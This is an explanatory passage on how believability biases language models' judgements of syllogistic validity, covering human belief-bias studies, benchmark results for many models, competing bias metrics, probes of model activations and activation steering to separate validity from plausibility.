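# Logical validity and conclusion plausibility inside language models: how they are represented and how steering separates them

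## Validity, plausibility and the tools for reading a model's activations

A deductive argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises, the statements it starts from, are all true. Validity does not depend on whether the conclusion is believable. Yet believability sways people when they judge validity, and it also sways large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Psychologists call this tendency belief bias, while researchers who study language models usually call it the content effect. Researchers have recently looked for its source in the numbers a model computes between reading an argument and giving a verdict, and have tried to weaken it by editing those numbers.

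Two short arguments show where the trouble lies. The first adapts an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*:

> All toasters are made of gold. Everything made of gold is a time-travel device. So all toasters are time-travel devices.

Nothing in it is true, yet it is valid, since anyone who granted the two premises would have to grant the conclusion. The second is an argument that Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, use to introduce the problem in people:

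> All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers.

Every line of this argument is true, but the argument is invalid. Replacing roses with humans shows the fault, since humans also need water but are not flowers.

A language model may well get both examples wrong. It learns by predicting text that people wrote, and *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) conjectures that most valid arguments in such text also have true premises. If this is right, a true conclusion is a good sign of a valid argument almost everywhere in the training text, and a model that relied on that sign would misjudge these two examples. The paper offers this as a possible cause but does not test it.

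### Syllogisms and the four cells

Most of the research uses syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion that relate three terms. The middle term ("made of gold" in the toaster argument) appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. Each statement takes one of four forms: All X are Y, No X are Y, Some X are Y, or Some X are not Y. Replacing the content words with letters gives the argument's abstract counterpart, which keeps only the logical form (for example, all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C). Most logicians hold that logical form alone determines validity, which would make an argument and its abstract counterpart either both valid or both invalid.

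A sound argument is valid and also has true premises, so its conclusion is true. Plausibility concerns only the conclusion, and whether it agrees with what people know of the world. Plausibility comes in degrees, but Bertolazzi and colleagues treat it as either true or false, which lets them compare it with validity, another yes-or-no property.

Validity and plausibility can combine in four ways. The examples below come from *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983), with "inexpensive" changed to "cheap".

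| Cell | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. |
| Valid, implausible | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. |
| Invalid, plausible | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. |
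| Invalid, implausible | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. |

The argument in the top row is valid because the second premise supplies at least one cheap addictive thing, and the first premise rules out its being a cigarette. The second row is valid for the same reason, with cigarettes and addictive things swapped. The third row is invalid because its premises would be true and its conclusion false if only cigarettes were addictive, every addictive brand were expensive, and a few non-addictive brands were cheap. The last row is invalid because the same would happen if all cigarettes were expensive and addictive while coffee was cheap and addictive.

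The two middle rows are conflict items, in which validity and plausibility disagree. This research relies mostly on them, because a reasoner who ignored logic and judged only by plausibility would answer every item in the other two rows correctly.

The design also uses each pair of premises and each conclusion once in a valid argument and once in an invalid one, so neither the premises nor the conclusion alone reveals whether an argument is valid. One imbalance remains in any design because, as Evans and colleagues point out, a valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise or premises whose presuppositions clash. Valid, implausible arguments are therefore odd even before the reader reaches the conclusion.

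### Why the number of valid forms depends on empty terms

Each of a syllogism's two premises can take four shapes, and the middle term can be placed in four ways, which gives 64 forms for the premises. The conclusion can also take four shapes, making 256 complete forms. Traditional logic counts 24 of these as valid, and *A Formalisation of Aristotle's Assertoric Syllogistic in Isabelle/HOL* (Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Wapniarski, 2025) proves all 24 with a computer proof assistant. Nine of the proofs also assume that some term in the argument applies to at least one thing, so only 15 forms are valid without that assumption.

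The form that medieval logicians named Darapti shows why. Its premises are that every C is B and every C is A, and its conclusion is that some A is B. For example, all unicorns have horns and all unicorns are horses, so some horses have horns. Modern logic reads "All unicorns have horns" as the claim that nothing is a unicorn without having a horn, which is true if there are no unicorns. Both premises are then true and the conclusion is false. If "all" instead implies that there are unicorns, which logicians call existential import, the premises are false and the form is valid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* (1997), most English speakers tend to understand "every" as having existential import.

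This determines which answers count as mistakes. Bertolazzi and colleagues assume that all terms apply to something and accept conclusions with the terms in either order. Under those rules, 27 of the 64 premise pairs yield a valid conclusion. The two valid arguments they use to illustrate the four cells both have the Darapti form. One infers "Some dogs are canines" from "All labradors are canines" and "All labradors are dogs". A model that strictly followed the modern reading would call that argument invalid and be marked wrong. The cigarette arguments avoid this problem because a premise with "some" is true only if the thing exists.

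### Belief bias in people

Evans and colleagues gave the four kinds of problem to undergraduates at Plymouth Polytechnic. In their first experiment, prose passages of about 80 words, written like pieces on current affairs, contained the premises. The students had to assume that everything in the passage was true and say whether the conclusion followed. Each student solved one problem of each kind, each on a different topic. The table shows the percentage who accepted the conclusion.

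| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Experiment 2 (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| Experiment 3 (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

On conflict items, the students were right 27%, 48% and 43% of the time in the three experiments, all below the 50% expected from guessing. Logic still affected their answers in the second and third experiments, where they accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones whether or not the conclusion was believable.

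The later experiments ruled out several simple explanations. In the second, some students saw the premises without the prose, and some did not have to explain their answers, but the pattern was the same in every group. In the third, students were told twice to answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed logically. An older theory attributed belief bias to people's habit of turning "All A are B" into "All B are A". That habit cannot be the cause here because all the premises began with "no" or "some", and those statements can be reversed without error.

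Belief affected acceptance of invalid arguments more than valid ones, by 84 percentage points compared with 46 in the first experiment. The students' thinking-aloud records were evidence against the idea that people check the logic only when they dislike the conclusion. Evans and colleagues could not tell which of two remaining explanations was right. One was that an invalid conclusion usually does not contradict its premises, so a student may feel free to go by belief. The other was that the materials were unbalanced. In a separate rating on a seven-point scale, the "true" conclusions scored near the top, while the "false" ones fell only about a point below the middle.

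Later work questioned whether belief harms reasoning at all or only changes how readily people answer "valid". Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, pooled 22 studies with 993 participants who had rated their confidence. They analysed the ratings with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of thing apart from the threshold at which that person says "yes". Across the whole collection, believability moved the threshold but did not change the ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, though individuals differed. On this account, a believable conclusion increases response bias, which is a general readiness to answer "valid" whatever the argument.

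In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues hypothesized from the human findings that language models would err in the same way. Researchers can study a model more closely than a person because they can record and change every number in its computation.

### From text to a verdict

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes how the model processes them. The model looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in a table. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and a final step turns the last vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses these probabilities to pick the next token. To get a judgement of validity, a researcher puts the argument in a prompt that asks for a verdict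 and checks whether the model outputs "valid" or "invalid".

These models are transformers. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector, and then a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately. Each step adds to the vector instead of overwriting it. If the vector h enters a layer, attention adds a vector a, the MLP adds a vector m, and h + a + m goes on to the next layer. This running sum is the residual stream, which *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes as a communication channel that all the components share. Here, "activation" means the value of the sum at one layer and one token. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers.

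A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at "flowers" in the first premise of the rose argument cannot contain information about the conclusion, which comes later. Only the last token of the prompt has access to the whole argument, and the model predicts its verdict from the vector at that token. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore take their measurements there.

### The tools on a toy model

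Suppose a model's last-token activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and one argument from each cell produced the activations below. Suppose also that the later layers output "valid" whenever the first number exceeded 2.5.

| Argument | Activation | Model's answer | Probe's probability of "valid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | (5, 4) | valid | 0.98 |
| Valid, implausible | (2, 0) | invalid | 0.98 |
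| Invalid, plausible | (3, 4) | valid | 0.02 |
| Invalid, implausible | (0, 0) | invalid | 0.02 |

The toy model gets both conflict items wrong. Its answers follow plausibility perfectly.

The last column comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to predict a property. In the usual version, which *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) describes, the probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. With weights of 4 and −3 and a constant of −4, both valid arguments in the toy get a total of 4 and both invalid ones get −4, or probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. The toy activations therefore contain information about validity, even though the answers don't depend on it. Probes are useful mainly because they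 can find such unused information, but this also means that a successful probe doesn't show whether the model uses the property. When activations have thousands of numbers and there are only a few hundred arguments, a probe can also fit chance patterns, so researchers need to test it on arguments that weren't in its training data.

A difference-in-means vector needs no training. The researcher averages the activations for the valid arguments and subtracts the average for the invalid ones. In the toy example, the averages are (3.5, 2) and (1.5, 2), so the validity vector is (2, 0). The same procedure for plausibility gives (4, 4) minus (1, 0), or (3, 4). The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations (the linear representation hypothesis). *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that variation unrelated to the concept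 averages out over many examples, provided it is spread equally over the two groups.

That proviso matters because Bertolazzi and colleagues sort arguments by the model's own answers rather than the correct ones, to find the direction behind the model's verdicts. If we do the same in the toy example, the "valid" group consists of the two plausible arguments, and the resulting vector is (3, 4), identical to the plausibility vector. Their plausibility vector comes from a separate task, in which the model labels single statements true or false, so the two vectors would not necessarily match in their case. But a vector built from a biased model's verdicts can still reflect some of the bias.

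Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For (2, 0) and (3, 4), the sum is 6 and the lengths are 2 and 5, so the cosine similarity is 0.6. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

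Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the change carries forward to all later layers, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes. Adding (2, 0) to the activation of the valid, implausible argument changes it to (4, 0), and the toy model then answers correctly. To measure how much control a vector has, Bertolazzi and colleagues try to flip every answer by adding the vector where the model said "invalid" and subtracting it where it said "valid". Steering power is the share of answers that flip, which is two out of four for (2, 0). Multiplied by 1.5, the same vector flips all four, including the two that were right, so high steering power is not evidence of better reasoning. The plausibility vector (3, 4) also flips all four verdicts on validity, although it was made without validity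 labels.

Adding (2, 0) to every argument makes the toy model answer "valid" three times out of four and get three answers right, up from two. Its logic has not improved, because it still accepts the invalid, plausible argument. The edit has only produced a response bias toward "valid". A real model's later layers are more complicated than a single cut-off, so a fixed vector may do more than produce a bias there, but a rise in accuracy alone cannot show that it has.

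### Present but unused, or never separate?

The toy model represents validity separately from plausibility but doesn't use that separation when it answers. Deleting the second number from each activation removes the separation. The valid arguments then sit at 5 and 2 and the invalid ones at 3 and 0, so no single cut-off divides the two groups, and a linear probe for validity would fail. The answers stay exactly the same, so their outputs don't distinguish the two models.

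Psychologists have a similar dispute about people. Reasoners who give the belief-based answer to a conflict item often take longer and feel less sure, and many researchers infer that they sense the logic but answer from belief anyway. Kosourikhina and Handley doubt this, arguing that some of these signs come from rules of thumb that happen to agree with logic in the usual test materials, such as accepting a conclusion whose wording matches the premises. The same doubt applies to probes, since a classifier that sorts valid from invalid arguments may be detecting a pattern of words rather than validity.

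The central question for language models is whether they represent validity separately from plausibility but fail to use that representation when they answer, or never separate the two. If a model does represent validity separately, a well-aimed edit to its activations could be enough to correct its verdict. Otherwise, the edit has no separate representation of validity to use, and correcting the verdict requires further training or logic supplied from outside the model.

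## How much believability sways models' validity judgements

The first evidence that believability sways models' reasoning came in 2022, when Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and their co-authors released an early version of *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. They found that models reasoned more accurately when the content of a problem agreed with world knowledge. In 2024, Leonardo Bertolazzi, Albert Gatt and Raffaella Bernardi had models choose among several possible conclusions to a syllogism. According to the later paper by Bertolazzi and colleagues, the models favoured plausible conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises.

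### Ten models answering in one word

That later paper has the most detailed figures. It covers ten openly downloadable models from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families. The researchers built 1,280 syllogisms from ten sets of nested categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Each of the 64 premise pairs appears with plausible and with implausible conclusions. The researchers told the models to reply only "valid" or "invalid", which left them no room to reason first. The effect is much smaller when models do reason first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each cell for the 30% of arguments that the researchers held back for testing. In the last column, 0 means plausibility made no difference and 1 means it decided every answer.

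| Model | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 28.7 | 80.8 | 93.1 | 0.418 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.0 | 32.2 | 86.7 | 99.0 | 0.361 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 60.9 | 67.5 | 98.0 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.7 | 70.1 | 80.0 | 95.1 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.3 | 60.9 | 90.8 | 97.1 | 0.213 |
| Gemma3-4B | 100 | 72.4 | 68.3 | 83.3 | 0.213 |
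| Qwen3-4B | 93.3 | 64.4 | 77.5 | 87.3 | 0.194 |
| Gemma3-27B | 98.7 | 74.7 | 81.7 | 94.1 | 0.182 |
| Gemma3-12B | 100 | 83.9 | 76.7 | 86.3 | 0.129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.0 | 89.7 | 85.8 | 92.2 | 0.063 |

Every model shows some effect. Size, given in each model's name in billions of parameters, matters less than generation. The smallest Qwen3 model is far less biased than the largest Qwen2.5 model. Qwen3-32B's score of 0.063 is close to what chance could produce, since the percentages imply only 75 to 120 arguments per cell. But its score averaged 0.079 over three wordings of the prompt, so a small effect is probably real.

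The same formula gives 0.65, 0.39 and 0.50 for the students in the three experiments of Evans and colleagues. Most of these models are therefore less swayed by belief than the students were, though the materials were very different. Belief affected the students most on invalid arguments, but it affects the models' accuracy on valid arguments at least as much as on invalid ones, and usually more. Qwen2.5-7B accepts every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 29% of those with an implausible one, a drop of 71 points, while its accuracy on invalid arguments changes by 12 points.

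### One set of answers, several scores

Other researchers measure the effect differently, and their numbers are not interchangeable. The four accuracies of Qwen2.5-32B, unrounded, are enough to show why:

- valid, plausible: 100
- valid, implausible: 60.92
- invalid, plausible: 67.50
- invalid, implausible: 98.04

Bertolazzi and colleagues measure how much more accurate models are when a conclusion's plausibility agrees with the argument's validity than when the two conflict. The difference is 100 − 60.92 = 39.08 points for valid arguments and 98.04 − 67.50 = 30.54 points for invalid ones. The average of these differences, called the gap score below, is 34.81 points, or 0.348. It also equals the difference between average accuracy when validity and plausibility agree (99.02%) and when they conflict (64.21%).

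*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measures bias by averaging two effects. The cross-plausibility effect is the difference between all plausible arguments and all implausible ones, here 83.75 against 79.48, or 4.27. The intra-plausibility effect is the difference between valid and invalid arguments at the same level of plausibility, here 32.50 for plausible arguments and 37.12 for implausible ones, or 34.81 on average. The mean of the two effects is 19.5, so the same answers look little more than half as biased as they do on the intra-plausibility effect alone.

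The gap score and the averaged score differ in more than scale. A model that answers "valid" to everything is not influenced by plausibility at all, and its gap score is 0. But it gets all valid arguments right and all invalid ones wrong, so its intra-plausibility effect is 100 and its averaged score is 50. A model whose answers depend only on plausibility also has an averaged score of 50.

| Answers | Accuracy | Gap score | Averaged score | Bias-penalised accuracy |
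|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.6 | 34.8 | 19.5 | 53.2 |
| Always "valid" | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Follows plausibility only | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Always correct | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The averaged score thus mixes the content effect with response bias, and this can happen with real models. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models abstract versions of their test arguments, with letters in place of content. Mistral-7B accepted all the valid ones, but also about 30% of the invalid ones. The gap score for these answers is practically zero, as it should be when there is no content to believe or disbelieve, but the averaged score is about 15.

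It is also not entirely clear how Valentino and colleagues combined their differences. With four cells of equal size, the mean described above can never exceed 50, yet their table gives 65.12 for Qwen2.5-1.5B when the prompt included worked examples. Weighting the cross-plausibility difference and the two intra-plausibility differences equally would allow a value that high, and would give Qwen2.5-32B 24.6 and the model that always says "valid" 66.7. The objection holds under either rule. The model that scored 65.12 had an accuracy of 51.92%, about what one would expect if it gave nearly everything the same answer or simply went by plausibility, and the score doesn't show which it did.

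Valentino and colleagues then divide accuracy by the content effect to get a single figure of merit. Dividing by a number that ought to be close to zero is risky. Before steering, their Qwen2.5-7B has an accuracy of 88.85 and a content effect of 5.39, a ratio of 16.5. Afterwards the figures are 89.90 and 0.96, and the ratio is 93.6. Accuracy has risen by one point and the content effect has fallen by about four and a half, but the headline improvement is 468%. If the remaining effect fell by another half a point, the ratio would roughly double again, and at zero it has no value. The ratio can even reward an edit that makes the model worse. Llama 3.1 8B with worked examples went from 40.58% accuracy to 30.67%, and its ratio rose slightly because the content effect fell too. (The SemEval-2026 competition on syllogisms tames the division with a logarithm, as *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task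 11* (2026) describes.)

Maraia and colleagues multiply instead. Their bias-penalised accuracy is

accuracy × (1 − gap),

where the gap is the difference between accuracy on belief-consistent and on conflict items, written as a fraction and without its sign. For Qwen2.5-32B this is 81.6 × (1 − 0.348) = 53.2. The score stays between 0 and 100 and behaves sensibly near zero bias. It has its own oddity, visible in the table: a useless model that always says "valid" gets 50, almost as much as a model that is right four times out of five. Dropping the sign also hides any case where a model leans against plausible conclusions. It is safest to read the score next to the four cell accuracies it came from.

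Before any steering, the six models that Maraia and colleagues tested had bias-penalised accuracies between 30.2 (Mistral-7B) and 79.4 (Gemma-3-12B) on English arguments. All six scored higher when letters replaced the ordinary words, with Mistral-7B rising to 85.0. Three of the six also appear in the table of ten models. Computing the same measure from that table gives 44, 68 and 76, whereas Maraia and colleagues report 51, 72 and 79. These figures agree fairly well, although both sets of arguments descend from the same 2024 study.

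Qwen2.5-7B has an averaged content effect score of about 36 when calculated from the cell accuracies that Bertolazzi and colleagues report, but Valentino and colleagues report 5.39 for a model of the same name and size. The choice of measure cannot explain a difference that large, so it must come from the arguments or the prompts. Valentino and colleagues drew their terms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and their implausible arguments include lines such as "All vegetations are institutions", which may be too strange to provoke much disbelief, though this explanation is a guess. The comparison does show that a content effect depends on the test as well as the model, so a single number for "the bias of Qwen2.5-7B" means little.

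### Stronger models

The ten models above are small by commercial standards. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models, some of them much larger, on 160 syllogisms. Forty were handwritten, and the rest were variants of these with the premises swapped, the content words replaced by nonsense such as "blargs" and "zimons", or both. The results combine four prompt styles, one of which asked the model to think step by step.

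| Model | Accuracy | Belief-consistent items | Conflict items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 | +0.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5 | 99.2 | 98.4 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3 | 100.0 | 98.6 | +1.4 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 96.0 | 99.6 | 92.1 | +7.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8 | 99.7 | 91.8 | +7.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8 | 85.3 | 53.6 | +31.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2 | 82.0 | 35.2 | +46.9 |
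| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4 | 61.7 | 75.4 | −13.7 |

The top rows are easy to interpret, because a model that gets 99% of conflict items right has almost no content effect left, whatever the measure. The lower rows are misleading because Poddar and colleagues labelled nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, which left the four cells unequal: 18 valid and believable, 58 valid and unbelievable, 20 invalid and believable, and 64 invalid and unbelievable. A model that always answered "invalid" would get 78% of the belief-consistent items right and 26% of the conflict items, and so would appear to have a belief bias of 52 points. The gap score is unaffected by response bias only when the cells are balanced or, as in the formula of Bertolazzi and colleagues, when each cell gets equal weight.

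This accounts for much of the bottom of the table. Llama 3.3 70B accepted less than half of the valid arguments. That general tendency to reject arguments would by itself produce a gap of roughly 23 points, leaving perhaps eight or nine for believability. For Llama 3.2 3B, which accepted only 16% of valid arguments, it would produce about 43 of the 47 points. Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, accepted 93% of valid arguments and more than half of the invalid ones, which would give a gap of about −25 points if believability had no influence. Its reported gap of −13.7 therefore includes a positive content effect of about 11 points, consistent with the 0.182 that Bertolazzi and colleagues found for the same model.

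Another reason for caution about the top rows is that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B are reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying even if the prompt asks for one word. Their near-perfect scores are good evidence of how such models behave in use, but much weaker evidence of how they would behave if they had to answer at once.

*LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) tests whether models can identify which of six candidate conclusions must be true given three to five premises. The theorem prover Z3 checked the answers. Half of the problems are in plain English and half use nonsense words from Lewis Carroll, so that "A human chased a donkey" corresponds to "A borogove snicker-snacked a tove". Across nine models, accuracy was 81.1% in English and 82.8% in nonsense. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 94% and 96%, and no model's two scores differed by more than seven points.

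Rabern and colleagues conclude that the models do not rely on the meaning of the words. This holds for their problems, which do not set belief against logic. People have no prior belief about whether Hazel kicked Lewis, so an English conclusion of this kind is as neutral as a nonsense one. The models could also reason at any length. The result shows that familiar vocabulary does no harm by itself, but there could still be a large content effect for conclusions that people know to be true or false.

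*LogicSkills* also asked models to describe a countermodel for some invalid arguments, meaning a small imaginary world in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. GPT-4o succeeded 10% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 13%, though they scored 87% and 96% when judging validity in nonsense words. Rabern and colleagues suspect that the models recognise surface patterns of good arguments without applying rules, which would make a high validity score weaker evidence of logical reasoning. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the countermodel task also requires a strict output format, and Qwen3-32B, which wrote reasoning about 7.5 times as long as the other models, succeeded almost 90% of the time.

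Prior beliefs still strongly influence some newer models in a related task, revising a belief when new evidence goes against it. *DERELAB* (2026) found significant confirmation bias on this task in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. GPT-5.1 had a bias score of 0.94 on one type and 0.25 on the other. Belief revision differs from judging validity, though, because prior beliefs can be a legitimate reason to doubt new evidence but never affect whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

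These results suggest that by 2025 believability had almost no effect on how the best models that reason before answering judged simple syllogisms. Their successors are unlikely to do worse on the same test. The large effects occur in small models and in models that must give a verdict immediately. Researchers have studied activations under these same conditions.

### A different threshold or a weaker grasp of logic

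A model's content effect, like belief bias in people, could come from a shifted threshold for answering "valid" or from a weaker ability to tell valid from invalid arguments. Psychologists have debated these two explanations since 2010, using signal detection theory.

In the version that Trippas and colleagues set out, each argument strikes the reasoner as having a certain strength. Strengths vary, and those of valid and invalid arguments form two overlapping bell curves, with the valid curve centred higher. The reasoner answers "valid" whenever the strength exceeds a threshold. The distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ (d-prime) and represents the ability to tell the two kinds apart. If the curves have the same width, it follows from the answers alone:

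d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of valid arguments accepted, F is the share of invalid arguments accepted, and z turns a share into the matching position on a standard bell curve.

Suppose d′ is 1. With the threshold halfway between the centres, the reasoner accepts 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones, a difference of 38 points. If the threshold moves down by one and a half standard deviations, the reasoner accepts 98% and 84%, a difference of only 14 points. The smaller difference makes the reasoner seem much worse at logic, even though its ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones hasn't changed.

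Dube, Rotello and Heit used this point in 2010 to challenge three decades of research. Since the experiments of Evans and colleagues, psychologists had noticed that the difference in acceptance between valid and invalid arguments was larger for unbelievable conclusions than for believable ones. Most theorists took this to mean that people reason better about conclusions they disbelieve. Dube and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence on a six-point scale, from very sure that an argument was invalid to very sure that it was valid. They then plotted acceptance of valid arguments against acceptance of invalid ones at several confidence thresholds. The points formed a curve, as the theory predicts, and the curve was the same for believable and unbelievable arguments. Dube and colleagues concluded that belief changes people's willingness to say "valid" but not their ability to tell valid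 arguments from invalid ones.

Critics replied that the plot is a straight line when people just answer "valid" or "invalid", as they do in most experiments, in which case the older analysis would be sound. Trippas and colleagues worried instead that pooling answers from many people can distort the curve, but their own analysis, which allowed for differences between people and between arguments, supported Dube and colleagues on average. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) also supported Dube and colleagues in *Belief bias is response bias*, using a more elaborate model of the decision. There may be exceptions, since *The neural correlates of belief bias* cites a 2013 experiment by Trippas and others in which believability did affect accuracy under some conditions, such as high cognitive ability, complex syllogisms and unlimited time.

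Even the studies that support Dube and colleagues cannot show whether believable conclusions lower the threshold or leave it in place and make every believable argument, valid or invalid, seem stronger. Both changes would have exactly the same effect on the answers. Trippas and colleagues point out that no experiment of this design can distinguish them, so they decline to call belief bias a shift of the threshold.

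A language model's activations offer a way around this. If the model's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones is intact, a probe for validity should separate them equally well whether their conclusions are plausible or implausible, though arguments with plausible conclusions might lie further toward "valid". Shifting those arguments toward "invalid" and the implausible ones toward "valid" would then remove most of the errors. If the ability suffers, the probe should do worse on one of the two groups, and no such shift could restore the missing distinction.

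Signal detection theory seems to fit models fairly well. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied it to a different kind of judgement and tried to change how readily models gave a certain answer, for example by stating how common that answer was. In the 14 comparisons where answers were not already clustered at one extreme, the threshold shifted reliably in all 14 and d′ in only three. The threshold also depended on the prompt, which is another reason to expect content effects to vary between studies.

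The published accuracies for the ten Qwen and Gemma models allow a rough check of the two readings. When the conclusion is plausible, Qwen3-14B accepts 97.3% of valid and 9.2% of invalid arguments, so d′ is about 3.3. When it is implausible, the model accepts 60.9% and 2.9%, and d′ is about 2.2. The threshold for accepting an argument shifts, as the response-bias account predicts, but the lower d′ suggests that the model also gets worse at telling valid from invalid arguments. In the other nine models d′ is also lower for implausible conclusions, by amounts ranging from negligible in Qwen3-32B to more than two standard deviations in Qwen2.5-7B (counting half an error where a model made none). Evans and colleagues' experiments showed the reverse, with a higher d′ for unbelievable conclusions.

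These estimates are crude, because several cells are close to 100%, where one or two answers can change d′ noticeably, and because nobody has shown that the two bell curves have equal widths in these models. The valid, implausible arguments also each have a false premise, which could explain the drop in another way, since a model that confuses validity with soundness would reject them even if the conclusion had no influence. Still, the drop is hard to explain if plausibility only moves the threshold.

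## Reading validity from activations with probes

Because a probe reads a model's activations directly, it can pick up a difference between valid and invalid arguments that the model's own answers miss. Valentino and colleagues trained probes on English syllogisms. Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, did the same and also tried their probes on translations. (This is a different paper from the one on abstract arguments.)

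### Training the probes

Valentino and colleagues took syllogisms from their set of about 16,000 and, keeping each model's weights fixed, recorded its activations after it had read the whole argument. They trained one linear classifier on these activations to label arguments valid or invalid, and another to label them plausible or implausible. They trained on the correct labels, whereas Bertolazzi and colleagues sort arguments by the model's answers. Both properties could be read from the activations, most clearly in the third quarter of the layers. Valentino and colleagues published these results as graphs, so the accuracies below all come from Bertolazzi and colleagues.

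It is unclear what the plausibility probe detects. In Valentino and colleagues' examples, the premises are as believable or as absurd as the conclusion. For instance, the conclusion "Some apples are institutions" follows the premises "All apples are vegetations" and "All vegetations are institutions". A probe could classify such arguments based on odd premises or unrelated nouns, without using the plausibility of the conclusion.

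Maraia and colleagues built their syllogisms by filling 24 logical schemes with nouns from WordNet. They trained on 70% of the arguments and tested on the other 30%. Their probe is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which limits overfitting. They used it to decide how to edit each activation.

The paper describes the probe's input in two different ways. In the main text, it is the average of the activations at every token of the argument, but in the appendix it is the activation at the last token only, taken from three to seven neighbouring layers and joined end to end. For Mistral-7B, seven layers of 4,096 numbers give 28,672 inputs. The difference matters because an average over all tokens includes the vectors at words such as "no" and "some", so a probe could read the quantifiers directly, whereas a probe on the last token can read only what attention has carried there.

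### The gap between probe and answer

The table compares the probe's accuracy with that of the same model's answers. Maraia and colleagues trained the probe only on English arguments, and the last two columns average its results over nine other languages.

| Model | Answers, English | Probe, English | Answers, other languages | Probe, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 78.1 | 97.3 | 65.3 | 87.1 |
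| Gemma-2-9B | 72.7 | 97.4 | 67.4 | 91.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.0 | 93.2 | 60.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9 | 91.7 | 57.6 | 82.7 |

In English, the probe is 19 to 33 points more accurate than the models' answers, and the gap is widest for the models that answer worst. Llama-3.1-8B does little better than guessing, yet a linear classifier sorts its activations correctly more than 90% of the time. This suggests that the models' activations contain information about validity that the models do not use when they answer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same argument about truth. It describes a probe that distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy in Llama-3-8B, and concludes that a wrong answer does not always mean the model could not distinguish them.

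The results in other languages seem to strengthen the inference. Maraia and colleagues used GPT-4 to translate the arguments into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Russian, Chinese, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, and the English probe still beat the models' answers by 20 to 25 points on average. The probe probably failed in some cases despite these averages. When it chose the edits, Mistral-7B reached 85.7% in French but 49.6% in Telugu, and Maraia and colleagues attribute most such losses to the probe.

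The transfer shows that the probe does not depend on English spelling, but not that it reads validity. "No", "kein" and "nessun" mean the same thing, and a multilingual model may well represent them alike. If it does, a probe that relied on quantifiers would also transfer from English to German or Italian.

### Validity or argument form?

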